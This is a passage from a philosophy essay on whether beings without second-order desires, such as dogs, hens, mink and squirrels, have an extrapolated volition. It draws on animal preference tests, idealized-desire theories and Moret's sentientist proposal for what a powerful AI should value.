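Suppose, for illustration, that a dog values a sweet drink at 5, water at 2 and severe illness at −100. The dog believes the drink is harmless, so it prefers the drink to water. But the drink is antifreeze, which tastes sweet and has a 0.9 chance of causing severe illness. Taking that risk into account, the drink's expected value is 5 − 90 = −85, so the dog would prefer water.

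We did not need the dog's opinion of its own taste for sweet things. Its liking for the drink still counts for 5 in the second calculation, but its dislike of being ill, another first-order attitude, outweighs it.

Water also remains the better choice even if the invented numbers change a lot. If illness stays at −100, water is better whenever the chance of illness is above 3 per cent. If the chance stays at 0.9, water is better as long as the dog assigns illness a value below about −3.3.

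We only need to add to our model of the dog the expectation that drinking from this bowl leads to vomiting and pain, which it already dislikes. The dog doesn't have to understand what antifreeze is. Some animals could not learn such an expectation themselves. Fraser and Matthews (1997) report in *Preference and Motivation Testing* that rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food by its flavour, but not when it differs only in colour or pellet size. Many fish swim away from water that contains copper, but generally fail to avoid phenol or selenium, even at lethal levels. These animals' choices are a poor guide to what they would choose if they knew the effects, so an extrapolation can serve their preferences better than their own choices do.

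Separating the dog's values from its beliefs in the first place is harder. A dog that laps up antifreeze might not know that it will be ill, or it might know and not mind. Both explanations fit this behavior, so to choose between them we would have to see how the dog behaves elsewhere, for instance whether it avoids a food that has made it sick before. In general, we can estimate an animal's values only from situations where it knows what it will get.

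The formula also leaves out time. Suppose the illness starts an hour after the dog drinks, and the dog discounts delayed outcomes as steeply as the pigeon in the earlier calculation, where k was 1 per second. When the dog is standing over the bowl, the expected value of the illness changes from −90 to −90 / 3,601, or about −0.025. The drink is then worth 4.975, so a perfectly informed dog would still drink it.

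The same dog would choose differently if it had to commit earlier. T seconds before it could drink, the water is worth 2 / (1 + T) and the antifreeze is worth 5 / (1 + T) − 90 / (3,601 + T). The water is worth more when T is greater than about 123 seconds.

Real dogs may be far more patient than this. But a dog could know exactly when it would fall ill and still care very little now, so giving it more information might not remove its impatience. Anyone who uses this procedure therefore has to decide when to consult the dog, or whether to leave its impatience out.

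Something similar may happen with real hens. Fraser and Matthews describe trap-nests, which a hen cannot leave until a handler releases it, sometimes after several hours without food, water or company. Hens keep using them, but this may reflect only how much they want a nest at the time, so it doesn't show that they don't mind being shut in.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) offers one way to stop a distant consequence from counting for too little. Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* explains that this means repeatedly confronting a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and "at an appropriate time". The dog would need to have the pain of the illness vividly in mind while it stood over the bowl.

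Brandt allows only facts and logic into the process. He rules out prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because they could bring in somebody else's values. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process. Brandt calls every other desire rational, meaning only that it isn't irrational to have it.

Brandt applies the test to basic desires, so his procedure goes further than the one we used on the dog. Suppose a man loathes all dogs because one bit him when he was four. He doesn't loathe them as a means to anything. But his loathing might fade if he repeatedly and vividly pictured how harmless most dogs are, and it would then be irrational in Brandt's sense. In the formula, the new information would have changed v as well as p. The man still doesn't need any attitude towards his loathing, since picturing the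 facts makes it fade whether or not he disapproves of it.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this confuses conditioning with deliberation. People form associations in childhood, often by extending a response from one thing to others that resemble it, and the therapy trains them to tell those things apart. On this view, Brandt has described how to distinguish healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

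That may be a serious problem for a theory of human rationality, but it makes the theory easier to apply to animals, since dogs also learn by association. A dog that fears every man in a hat because one kicked it might lose the fear after meeting enough harmless men in hats. This would roughly match Brandt's therapy, provided that nobody rewarded the dog, since Brandt excludes rewards.

However, Brandt describes the therapy as reflection on available information, meaning facts rather than one's own desires, and a dog can't do much of this. If the therapy can't begin, no desire fails it, so all the dog's desires count as rational by default. Sennett raises the same difficulty about severely withdrawn people, such as some adults with psychosis, whom he says such methods do not affect. Brandt accepted a milder version of this result, in which a desire is rational if someone learned it so firmly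 in early life that nothing can extinguish it. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then have a rational desire to go on eating.

He suggests a third category, non-rational desires, for those on which the facts have no effect. Desires that the facts would weaken are irrational, and desires that the facts would create or strengthen are rational. A dog's hunger would probably be non-rational. So would a person's hunger, but we would still count it when working out what the person wants. Whichever label we prefer, we shouldn't drop a desire from an extrapolation just because information cannot change it.

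### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, assesses a person's good by consulting an ideal advisor, an imagined, fully informed version of that person. His example is Lonnie, who feels miserable while travelling abroad. He craves a tall glass of milk, something familiar that he hopes will settle his stomach. But he is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse. Plenty of clear liquid would soon make him better and even help with his homesickness.

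Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and reasons faultlessly about means and ends. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, not what he wants for himself. He can see how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids, but also what will happen if Lonnie stays dehydrated, so he would want to want the clear liquids.

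This is a desire about a desire, but it belongs to the advisor. The actual Lonnie needs only first-order desires, such as his craving and his wish to feel better, so he could be a wanton.

Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's position, so that Lonnie-Plus's own circumstances don't distort the answer. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything, so he wants no more information for himself, but he might well want it in Lonnie's place. Lewis also appeals to a desire to desire, but for him this is what valuing something is, whereas Railton uses it to find out what is good for Lonnie. Railton says we could ask, more generally, what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek. The answer might then be "water", with no mention of Lonnie's desires.

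In a footnote, Railton says that a Lonnie who has learned only what milk would do to him "would no longer want his desire for milk to be effective", which is a second-order volition. People often react like that, but the example would work just as well if Lonnie put the glass down and looked for something else to drink, as an animal might.

It is less clear what a dog's version of Lonnie-Plus would be. A dog with unlimited powers of thought would have gained far more than information, and it might want things no dog wants. Fortunately, Railton doesn't think that Lonnie-Plus's wants make anything good for Lonnie. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, including his tastes and how they could change, and those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he does. Railton adds that if we had a general theory of how desires vary with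 beliefs, we could apply it directly to the facts about Lonnie, without imagining another person. The antifreeze calculation is a crude attempt to do this for a dog.

Railton also describes how Lonnie might find out what is good for him without an advisor or much thought. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, which is also familiar, drinks a few bottles, and wakes up the next morning feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he is somewhat inclined to look for 7-Up or something like it. Over several trips he comes to want clear liquids and dislike milk when he feels that way, though he may never know why. Railton calls this "largely unreflective experimentation", and a dog could learn in the same way.

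He doesn't claim it is reliable. People can live a normal life without discovering some of their most important interests, and the less direct the connection between a choice and its results, the less likely they are to learn from it. The antifreeze is an extreme case, since a dog that drinks enough of it will die before learning to avoid it.

### Letting animals try the options

Experimenters can set up this kind of learning deliberately and more safely. They let an animal experience several options and then record which it chooses. The idea that this could help settle welfare questions goes back to W. H. Thorpe, an ethologist on a British government committee on farm animals. In 1965 he described African buffalo that people had captured, kept in pens, and then released into Nairobi National Park. Towards nightfall the buffalo came back and tried to get into the paddocks. Thorpe thought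 that because they had lived in both places, we could in effect ask them which they preferred.

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) gave hens free access to a battery cage and a larger indoor pen, for 12 hours according to Fraser and Matthews. The hens showed no preference, and Dawkins suggests that they may not have found the pen different enough from the cage. In another experiment, each hen walked into a T-shaped maze, where turning one way led to five minutes in a cage and turning the other led to five minutes in an outdoor run.

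This time the hens preferred the run. Those that had lived outside chose it consistently. Those from battery cages tended to choose the cage at first, but a few minutes' experience of the run was enough to change their choice.

The caged hen's first choice looks like Fred's request for box A, since the hen picks the cage because it doesn't know what the run is like and picks differently once it does. Another explanation is that hens dislike unfamiliar places, in which case the few minutes in the run made it familiar rather than correcting a belief. But since hens with very different histories ended up making the same choice, the early preference for the cage probably reflects what those hens were used to more than which place suits a hen better.

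A choice between two things doesn't show how strongly an animal prefers one of them, which the antifreeze calculation also needs. Dawkins tested hens' preference for the run against food and against the company of other hens. In a later experiment, she kept hens without food for 0, 3 or 12 hours, then let them choose between a cage with food and a cage with litter for dust-bathing. After three hours without food, they seemed to want to dust-bathe about as much as they wanted to eat. Replacing the invented 5 and 2 with real numbers would require a series of such comparisons to put different desires on a common scale.

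Experimenters can also increase the work an animal must do for a reward. In one study that Fraser and Matthews describe, pigs had to press a plate with their noses to get either food or contact with another pig. When the number of presses for each reward rose from 1 to 30, the pigs pressed enough to get about as much food as before, but not as much social contact.

In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) tested how hard mink would work for access to several resources offered at once. According to the manuscript of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, each of 16 mink lived in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven compartments. One compartment had a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Five others held a raised platform, a box of hay to nest in, toys, a plastic tunnel, and a changing supply of new objects such as traffic cones. The last was empty,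 to measure how much the mink valued extra space. The experimenters added weight to the doors, from nothing up to 1.25 kilograms, and kept each weight in place for a week.

The pool came first on all four measures, including the heaviest door a mink would push to reach it and how little visits dropped as the doors got heavier. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, the mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay, their second choice.

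Mason and colleagues then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours. The stress hormone cortisol rose in their urine by about 34 per cent when they lost the pool and by 50 per cent when they lost their food. It did not rise when they lost the hay or the empty compartment. The manuscript reports no significant difference between the first two increases. But the test statistic for that comparison is 2.47, and elsewhere the same paragraph reports 2.45 as significant. Unless the comparison used a stricter test, the claim that losing the pool was as stressful as losing food is doubtful. Mink that became more active also tended to produce more cortisol, so exertion may explain part of the rise.

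*The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* finds that experiments in which mink work for access to swimming water consistently show that they value it highly, but that the research as a whole is more mixed on whether they need it. This disagreement matters a good deal for deciding whether mink suffer on farms, but less for extrapolation. A farmed mink that has never seen a pool may not miss it, and the stress results can't show whether it does, because the mink in those studies already knew about the pool. We can still predict that a mink without that experience would choose the pool if it found out what a pool was like.

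### When experience changes what the animal wants

A choice test resembles information-only idealization only if experience informs the animal without giving it new basic desires, which is often hard to determine. In one experiment, sows spent three weeks in pens with several kinds of floor. At first they strongly preferred concrete, which they were used to, but this preference gradually weakened. They may have found out that the metal and plastic floors were safe. Fraser and Matthews suggest that the sows may also have needed practice to walk and lie down on these floors with confidence, in which case they gained a skill as well as information.

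Other changes come from the animal's condition rather than from learning about the options. Pigs like straw for foraging, but whether they lie on it depends on how warm they are, and sows want it much more just before they give birth. The 2 that our dog assigns to water would also be higher on a hot day. None of these desires is a mistake that more information would correct, so an extrapolation has to specify the animal's condition.

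Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, adds that what an animal wants can depend on how well it is doing, and that people can change what animals want by how they breed and house them. A hen in poor condition might have little interest in a run it would enjoy if healthy. And a breeder could presumably produce hens that are content to stay in cages. If we hold those hens' basic desires fixed, the extrapolation will favour the cage, however much information we add. This resembles Wilcox's case of the dog that no longer wants walks after an operation. Adding information cannot settle whether we should go by the desires an animal has now or those it would have had without the interference.

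The design of the test can affect the results too. In one experiment sows tended to give birth in the narrowest stall, and in another they strongly preferred the widest. The stalls in the first experiment had solid walls and were open at both ends, so the sows may have liked the narrowest one because it hid them better, or because they could walk straight through it. An experimenter who relied on either test alone could have wrongly concluded that sows have a general preference about width.

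### Whether the dog has anything to extrapolate

If dogs are wantons, the antifreeze example seems to refute the claim that "what the dog would want" refers to nothing, provided that the result is definite and comes from the dog. The result is definite once we have settled when to consult the dog, which we don't need to do if the consequences are immediate, as in the biscuit cupboard example.

We can check that the result depends on the dog's desires by keeping the facts the same and changing the desires. Suppose another dog hardly minds being ill and values illness at −1. For this dog the antifreeze is worth 5 − 0.9 = 4.1, which is more than water is worth. The procedure gives the two dogs different answers because they want different things. By contrast, if we turned Fred into a potted plant, the leaves would wave in the same way whatever he had wanted.

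Real animals have also shown preferences that people did not expect. Thorpe's committee had said that fine "chicken wire" didn't suit hens' feet, and recommended a heavier mesh for cage floors. In 1973, Hughes and Black tested which floor hens preferred by giving them cages with a different floor in each half. The hens had no strong preferences, but on the whole they favoured the chicken wire. The committee may still have been right about what is good for hens' feet, but the preference for chicken wire can't have come from the committee.

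A defender of the argument might object that the procedure also works on the robot vacuum cleaner with a faulty map, which few people would say has a volition. This is a fair objection to treating every such prediction as a volition. But unlike the robot, a wanton has wants, and the dog seems to be attracted to its drink in Heathwood's sense.

The defender could also insist that a desire counts as a volition only if the being endorses it. A wanton would then have no extrapolated volition, but only because of how the defender defines "volition". Someone deciding which bowl to put down can still work out that the dog would choose water if it knew what was in the bowls.

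So the strongest of the three conclusions, that a wanton has nothing to extrapolate, is wrong for any being that has basic desires, along with expectations we can correct. It would be true of a being whose desires did not depend on any expectations, but dogs, hens and mink are not like that. The two weaker conclusions are unaffected, because working out what the dog would choose does not show that its choice has authority, or that information would settle every choice it faces.

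Someone might still hold that this kind of extrapolation is good enough for dogs but not for people. *Human and Animal Well‐Being* (2021) takes a similar position about welfare, proposing that animals benefit from getting what they desire, while humans benefit from satisfying desires for which they can offer reasons. The philosopher Eden Lin objects to such theories, arguing that the correct account of well-being can't differ between kinds of beings. Information-only idealization avoids that objection because it treats Fred and the dog the same way. If people need something more, they must face questions that corrected beliefs do not answer, and a dog may face some of those questions too.

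## What added information leaves unsettled

Suppose a dog has a bad tooth. A visit to the vet today would cause it 10 units of fear and pain. If it stays at home, the tooth will ache for six days, starting tomorrow, at 3 units a day, and will then be fine. We know all this for certain and put it into our model of the dog.

If a day of ache counts the same whenever it comes, the visit spares the dog 6 × 3 = 18 at a price of 10, so the dog would go. But suppose each day's delay halves the weight. The ache then comes to

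3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64) ≈ 2.95

and the dog would stay at home. The two answers change places when each day's delay takes about 17 per cent off the weight. Both versions of the dog have true beliefs and dislike fear and toothache equally. They differ only in how much they care today about the days ahead.

Asking the dog earlier wouldn't get a more sensible answer here, as it could with the antifreeze, because a constant rate of halving shrinks the weight of the ache and the visit in the same proportion. Asking later wouldn't help either, because on any morning of that week the rest of the ache counts for less than 6 and the visit still counts for 10. This dog would never choose to go, even if the tooth were going to ache for the rest of its life.

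### Weighing today against tomorrow

Choice tests might show how impatient a real dog is. If it turned out to give an outcome half as much weight for each day of delay, we would still have to decide whether its impatience is part of what it wants or a flaw in how it pursues what it wants, and learning more about teeth and vets wouldn't help us decide.

A second-order desire to be prudent might settle how much weight to give a person's future feelings when added information does not. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* imagines someone who knows at 20 that at 60 they will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about much. If this person also wishes they looked further ahead, we have a reason to give the later fear more weight when we extrapolate what they want. We have no such reason with a dog, which has no wishes about how far ahead it looks.

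Even for the 20-year-old, the reason is weaker than it looks. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) reports Michael Smith's argument that people who derive all reasons from desires cannot explain why a second-order desire should count for more than a stronger desire. This is close to Watson's objection to Frankfurt. The 20-year-old might also have the opposite second-order desire, to be the sort of person who lives for the day.

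We could try to do without second-order desires by comparing the strength of first-order ones. The dog pulls hard on its lead outside the surgery, and nothing it does today shows a comparable desire to avoid Thursday's ache. But this comparison measures both desires today, when only one harm is close. If we measure each desire on the day it is frustrated, the ache counts for 18 again.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, measures desires in this second way. He imagines not wanting to go to the dentist because of the drill, even though he knows the visit is in his long-term interest. On the theory he defends, getting what you want for its own sake is good in itself for you, in proportion to how intensely you want it while you are getting it. Avoiding the drill is therefore good in itself, but it leads to toothache and difficulty eating, so his life as a whole would contain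 more frustration and less satisfaction. He adds that if he were going to die just after the appointment time either way, he would be better off skipping it.

Heathwood's theory works equally well for the dog, since it requires no reflection or idealization, and it gives the best reason to take the dog to the vet. But the theory is about which life would be better for someone, and we were asking what the dog would choose. The equal weight Heathwood gives to different days is part of his theory of welfare, and we haven't found that the dog weighs them equally.

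Regret is another possible guide. Fred, who asked for the wrong box, will later wish he had chosen differently. On Thursday the dog will want its tooth to stop hurting, but it presumably won't think back to Monday. People's regrets also tend to depend on what is going wrong at the moment. A man in the dentist's chair may regret coming, but he might also have regretted staying at home.

We could replace regret with a count of the days on which the dog would be better off in the other life. That count favors the visit, six days to one. But if the ache lasted only two days, the count would still favor the visit, two days to one, even though going to the vet would do the dog 10 units of harm to prevent 6.

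Some impatience probably comes from failing to imagine how bad a later ache will feel, and a better forecast would cure it. Sobel quotes Henry Sidgwick, who wanted desires to rest on "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". But we would still have to decide how vivid Saturday's ache should be to the dog on Monday. If we make it as vivid as a present ache, we have more or less decided that all days count equally, and if we make it fainter because it is further away, we have kept some of the dog's discount.

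David Velleman raised a related objection to Brandt in 1988. The same facts can be vividly represented in different words or pictures, which may move a person differently, so there may be no single answer to what he would want if he vividly represented the facts. The same problem arises for a dog, whose expectation of the vet we could accurately model as the smell of the waiting room, the needle, or the relief that evening.

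None of this matters if every plausible weighting gives the same answer. Suppose the dog's real weighting lies between halving the weight of each successive day and counting all days equally. If the visit cost 2, the dog would go under any of these weightings. If it cost 20, the dog would stay at home under all of them. The answer depends on the weighting only when the cost is between about 2.95 and 18, as it is for a visit that costs 10.

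### Facts a dog could not take in

When someone moves the dog's biscuits, we correct a belief it already has. When its bowl contains antifreeze, we add an expectation that it lacks but could learn. Vaccination is harder because the needle hurts now and protects the dog next winter from a disease it has never had. A dog can learn that one event follows another, but here the benefit is that it doesn't get sick. To understand this, the dog would need some concept of disease, prevention and next winter. A dog with those concepts would probably think differently about much else, so we would have given it new capacities as well as a new fact.

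But we can do the calculation from the antifreeze case without supposing that the dog has the belief. We need only the probability of each outcome and the value the dog places on it. We know that the vaccine makes fever and weakness less likely, and the dog dislikes both. Calling the result "what the dog would choose if it knew" is slightly misleading, because no ordinary dog could know what the vaccine does, but the result still depends on the dog's own likes and dislikes.

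A stricter approach would limit the information to what the being could grasp. In a review of the philosopher Connie Rosati, Norlin (1995) suggests a similar limit for people, with "full information" perhaps meaning everything a person can know instead of everything there is to know. Applying this limit to animals would often defeat the purpose of adding information. For example, the fish that fail to avoid phenol apparently can't detect it, so one that knew everything it could know might still swim into it and die.

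It seems better to limit the outcomes an extrapolation considers than the facts it uses. It can use any fact about cause and effect, as long as that fact leads to an outcome the animal can like or dislike.

Some facts have no bearing on anything a dog desires. Suppose a dog's owner only pretends to be fond of it, but so well that the dog is never treated any differently. Most people would mind if they found out that a friend was doing this. The dog can't distinguish real affection from a perfect imitation, so we have no value to assign to the difference. Assigning zero would mean that the dog ranks the two equally, when it has no attitude to the difference. If a second owner was truly fond of the dog but otherwise the same, the dog's desires would not favour either owner.

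The sincere owner might still be better for the dog. Many philosophers think that something can be good in itself for a person only if the person can care about it, but Sarch (2010) argues that the main arguments for this view fail. If he is right, and the same holds for dogs, sincere affection could benefit a dog that has no idea what sincerity is, but the sincerity still wouldn't be something the dog would want.

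### Information that changes basic desires

A dog that recognises the road to the vet may start to tremble and refuse a biscuit. It refuses because it is afraid of where it is going, not because it has learned anything bad about biscuits. If our model of a well-informed dog refuses food out of such fear, we shouldn't conclude that the real dog's volition is to go hungry.

Information-only idealization avoids this problem by definition, since it holds basic desires fixed and ignores how the information would affect the dog's mood. This is easy in a thought experiment, where we specify the dog's values ourselves. It is harder for an experimenter who informs a real animal by letting it try things, because the experimenter sees only what the animal chooses afterwards.

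Sometimes a change in desire also seems to be what we should count. In one of Sobel's examples, someone has no desire for pineapple because they have never tried it, but they would love the taste. We could say they wanted pleasant tastes all along and didn't know pineapple would give them one. Donald Hubin defends a view like this, on which only actual basic desires count. On his view, if someone is disappointed when they get what they thought they wanted, that is a sign they never had a basic desire for it. Alternatively, tasting pineapple might give someone a new basic desire, as getting to know a person might.

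The same question arises for a farmed mink that has never seen a pool. It may already want something the pool would provide, such as a place to search for food. If so, we can hold its desires fixed and conclude that it would choose the pool. But if it would want to swim only after trying it, holding its desires fixed gives the pool no value. In both cases, the mink would behave the same way once it had tried the pool.

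### Comparing whole lives

Choosing between two lives requires an enormous amount of information. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that we cannot workably identify someone's well-being with the preferences they would have if they were fully informed. One difficulty is that we may have to live a life to know what it is like, and living one life can keep us from experiencing another as we otherwise would. In his example, nobody could sample all their possible first kisses, because after one of them the others would no longer be first kisses.

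We might imagine erasing the person's memory after each life and restoring every memory at the end. But someone who remembered a hundred lives would be very different from any of the people who lived them, and might misjudge what those lives were like from the inside. Sobel also suggested that such a person might go mad, or might judge our lives so limited that we would be better off dead.

Some of this applies to dogs. A dog that has always lived in a kennel may be fairly content there, but if we let it run on a farm to find out which it prefers, we may make the kennel worse for it. The worry about madness and contempt doesn't apply, because it concerns an advisor with a far larger mind than the being it advises, and idealization that only adds information doesn't create such an advisor.

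Rosati's 1995 objections depend more on human psychology. As Norlin explains, Rosati argues that an ideal advisor may need emotional capacities we lack in order to understand all our options, and may then care about things we don't. To grasp how a tactless person hurts her friends, her advisor has to feel for the friends. If the tactless person has no empathy, her advisor's wishes may not matter to her. A dog doesn't raise this problem if we hold its desires fixed, because our model of the dog never acquires the extra concerns.

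Rosati also doubts that a single advisor could appreciate very different lives. Norlin contrasts picking licorice ice cream over peach, which leaves a person's tastes unchanged, with deciding whether to become more sensitive to other people or stay deliberately blind to their feelings, which is a choice about which sensibilities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both of those lives would be so changeable that it might have no personality left to make it prefer one.

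Most of a dog's choices are like the choice of ice cream. But the choice between raising a puppy as a guard dog and raising it as a family pet affects what the dog will come to enjoy and fear. Each grown dog would presumably prefer the life it was used to, and the puppy doesn't yet have the tastes of either. So Rosati's second objection can apply to a simple mind while it is still developing.

Another of her points applies only to beings that reflect. She argues that full-information accounts can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with their current motives, which may conflict with the person's ideals. Beaulieu discusses this claim in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* and replies by treating the ideals as part of the person's motivational system. If this is right, we have more to work with when we extrapolate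 a person than when we extrapolate a dog with no ideals, but also more conflicts to resolve.

None of these objections rules out comparing some lives. Norlin notes that Rosati shows only that an ideal advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern points out that the argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes. If we allow some mistakes, the judge can work with incomplete information. A commenter there compares a day spent reading a good book with a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons, and has no trouble saying which is better. Another argues that an account of someone's good doesn't need to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't need to classify every head. We may not be able to say whether a puppy would rather grow up as a guard dog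 or a pet, but we know it wouldn't want to starve in either role.

### Whether there is a reason to idealize

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic objection. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to check our watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we would have no reason to check. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear why we should improve those desires before consulting them. Improving desires makes sense if they are evidence of what is good independently of them, but people who idealize desires usually deny this.

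Enoch thinks that philosophers who base value on desires face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to use actual desires, but actual desires often give the wrong answers. Idealized desires give better answers, but he thinks the only good reasons for idealizing are reasons to give up the theory. He argues that getting the right answers doesn't justify idealizing, because many different theories could be adjusted to do that. He allows an exception for people who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

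Sobel replies in his 2009 paper that someone who wants a thing because they have a false idea of it doesn't really want it as it is, and that we give them accurate information so that their desire will respond to the thing itself. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have them cleanse their palate between flavours and might vary the order, without knowing which flavour will win. The procedure aims to get the facts right about what each flavour is like to eat, not about which one the person ought to prefer.

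Sobel's answer seems good, and it applies to animals. The dog wants the antifreeze as a harmless sweet drink, but antifreeze is poisonous. Bernard Williams argued instead that any rational agent has a general interest in being factually informed, a reason Sobel rejects. If this interest is a desire to have well-informed desires, a wanton lacks it, and Williams's reason wouldn't cover the dog. Sobel's reason does, because it requires only that the dog want something and be wrong about what that thing is like.

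However, Sobel's reason doesn't apply to the decision about the vet. A dog that knows exactly what six days of toothache are like and still cares little about them on Monday isn't wrong about anything. If we make it care more about future pain because we are sure it should go to the vet, we are in the position Enoch describes. We already have an idea of the right answer from what we know about the dog's welfare, and we are changing the dog's preferences to match it.

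Others give up idealizing because of its difficulties. Gwern's post draws on a 1999 paper, *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, in which Mark Murphy argues that the usual reasons for appealing to what people would want with better information do not justify doing so. Murphy also suggests that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms.

Many of our earlier results hold without idealization. The dog at the wrong cupboard already wants biscuits, so we can satisfy an actual desire by opening the right cupboard. Heathwood also appeals to actual desires in the case of a thirsty man beside a polluted river. Drinking would satisfy the man's thirst, which is good in itself, but the illness that followed would frustrate many other desires he would actually have. We could say the same of the antifreeze, without asking what a better-informed dog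 would choose. This approach suits a wanton because it relies only on desires the wanton has or will have, but we still have to weigh one day's desires against another's.

### Choosing an ideal self

Extrapolation can be indeterminate for reflective adults too. Suppose Ines is 25 and wants to make music, live near her parents and do some good. We could extrapolate her into a violinist in a foreign orchestra who sends money home, a music teacher in her home town, or a nurse who plays at weekends. Each version of Ines is well informed and has consistent desires, and each thinks the actual Ines should become more like her.

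It is unclear how to pick the version closest to the actual Ines, because one version might keep more of her present desires while another keeps the strongest ones. Closeness is also an odd reason to prefer a version, since we idealize people because their present desires may be mistaken.

The ideal versions could also vote. Each would rank the options, with higher ranks earning more points, and Ines should do whatever got the most points. This would probably avoid the more extreme options, and a clever enough voting rule might avoid most ties. But Ines could hardly work out the result for herself. She might also feel no inclination to follow it, since the versions that voted for it might have done so for incompatible reasons.

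A third solution is modelled on trusteeship. We imagine Ines surveying all her ideal versions and choosing one to trust with authority over her life. She should then do what that version would want her to do. This gives the last word to the actual Ines, who is the least informed of them all, but idealization has already removed the options that rest on mistakes, so she can't go badly wrong by her own standards. Her choice also makes the result more her own. She isn't absolutely bound by it, but if she later wants to follow a different version, we have to extrapolate her again, starting from a person who has already made a commitment and may have moved house for it.

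The dog with the toothache also has at least two ideal versions, a patient one and an impatient one, but it can't choose between them because it can't think about versions of itself. If we showed it both options and let it pick, as in a choice test, it would pick with its present impatience, which is the trait in dispute. Ines's impatience could affect her choice as well, but she might notice this and object to it. Her choice is a higher-order attitude, since she is deciding which desires to be guided by. The trusteeship solution therefore depends on higher-order attitudes, and a wanton can't use it.

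Someone else has to choose for the dog, as trustees often do for people who could not have appointed them, such as small children. The owner's choice can't get its authority from a choice made by the dog, so the owner needs another justification. Heathwood's comparison of 18 with 10 provides one. The owner can take the dog to the vet because the resulting life would be better for the dog, without claiming that the dog would have chosen that life.

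### Whether reflective adults escape

Extrapolating a wanton's volition therefore gives a determinate result on some questions but not others. It can settle whether a dog would want to drink antifreeze if the illness comes soon, or to visit the vet if the visit causes it very little distress. It has no determinate result when the answer depends on how the dog should weigh different times, or on which tastes a puppy should grow up to have. These are important questions for a dog, although its welfare can guide us on many of them.

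An adult can settle such questions in ways that a dog can't. If Ines had the toothache, she could decide that she wanted to be prudent and let that desire settle the matter. But until she decided, the question would be as open for her as for the dog, and in a different mood she might decide differently. She also faces questions that a dog never does, such as whether to become more sympathetic or more single-minded. Her second-order desires may settle the toothache question and still leave her undecided between the orchestra and the school.

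The dog can't answer some of these questions for itself because it lacks second-order desires. But that lack doesn't explain why the questions are open, since the same questions are open for people until they choose.

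## Giving the being a capacity to reflect inside the model

The second main reply to the argument that a wanton has nothing to extrapolate is to model the being with a capacity to reflect, as well as with corrected beliefs. A dog can't choose between versions of itself, but we could model a dog that can, and ask that dog to choose.

Moret worked out the reply in 2023, in a proposal he calls Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Under this proposal, a very powerful AI would do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they had much more time and better conditions for thinking. Sentient beings are those that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, so squirrels would get the same improvements as people.

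The AI would make a detailed model of each squirrel's mind, improve the models, and act on the preferences that the improved models had in common. Moret isn't proposing to alter the actual squirrels' brains, which would suddenly make every squirrel about as intelligent as the AI. Yudkowsky had described human extrapolation in the same way. The model should approximate what would happen if we put new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, and asked your opinion after you had grown up for another fifty years, but nobody would actually do these things to you.

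### What people and squirrels both lack

Moret accepts that many animals can't think abstractly about their goals or reflect on their values. But people can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. Fred the hunter-gatherer would need years of schooling before he could say what he would want an AI's code to look like. The extrapolation gives that schooling to a model of him. If we can do that for Fred, Moret sees no reason in principle why we couldn't do something similar for a squirrel, whose mind is probably simpler to model.

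This is a good answer to anyone who says that a squirrel has no extrapolated volition just because it can't reflect now. We don't deny that Fred has an extrapolated volition because of his present incapacities, so we need a better reason to deny that the squirrel has one.

However, adding the ability to reflect is enough only if the being already has some wish about what to become. Fred already hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone, so we know how to develop the model of him. A squirrel wants the next nut and wants to get away from the hawk, but as far as anyone knows, it has no wish to become one kind of squirrel rather than another, so whoever builds the model would have to choose for it.

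In the extreme case, a thing has no wants at all. Arena Magazine's *A solved world*, a review of a book by Nick Bostrom, mentions a story in which somebody "exalts" a space heater until it can speak. It would be odd to say that the heater had always wanted whatever it wants once it can talk. The squirrel is a better candidate because it already wants some things, but those wants may not cover the questions we would ask the improved model.

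Fred's wish to be free of hatred indicates how to extrapolate his volition from what Yudkowsky calls the foothills of his current self. The squirrel's volition could be extrapolated in several ways, and nothing in the squirrel favours any of them.

Suppose a squirrel chases its neighbours away from an oak tree. We make three copies of our model of it and give each copy the ability to approve or disapprove of its own desires. We can't add this ability by itself, because the model needs some basis for approving of some desires and not others.

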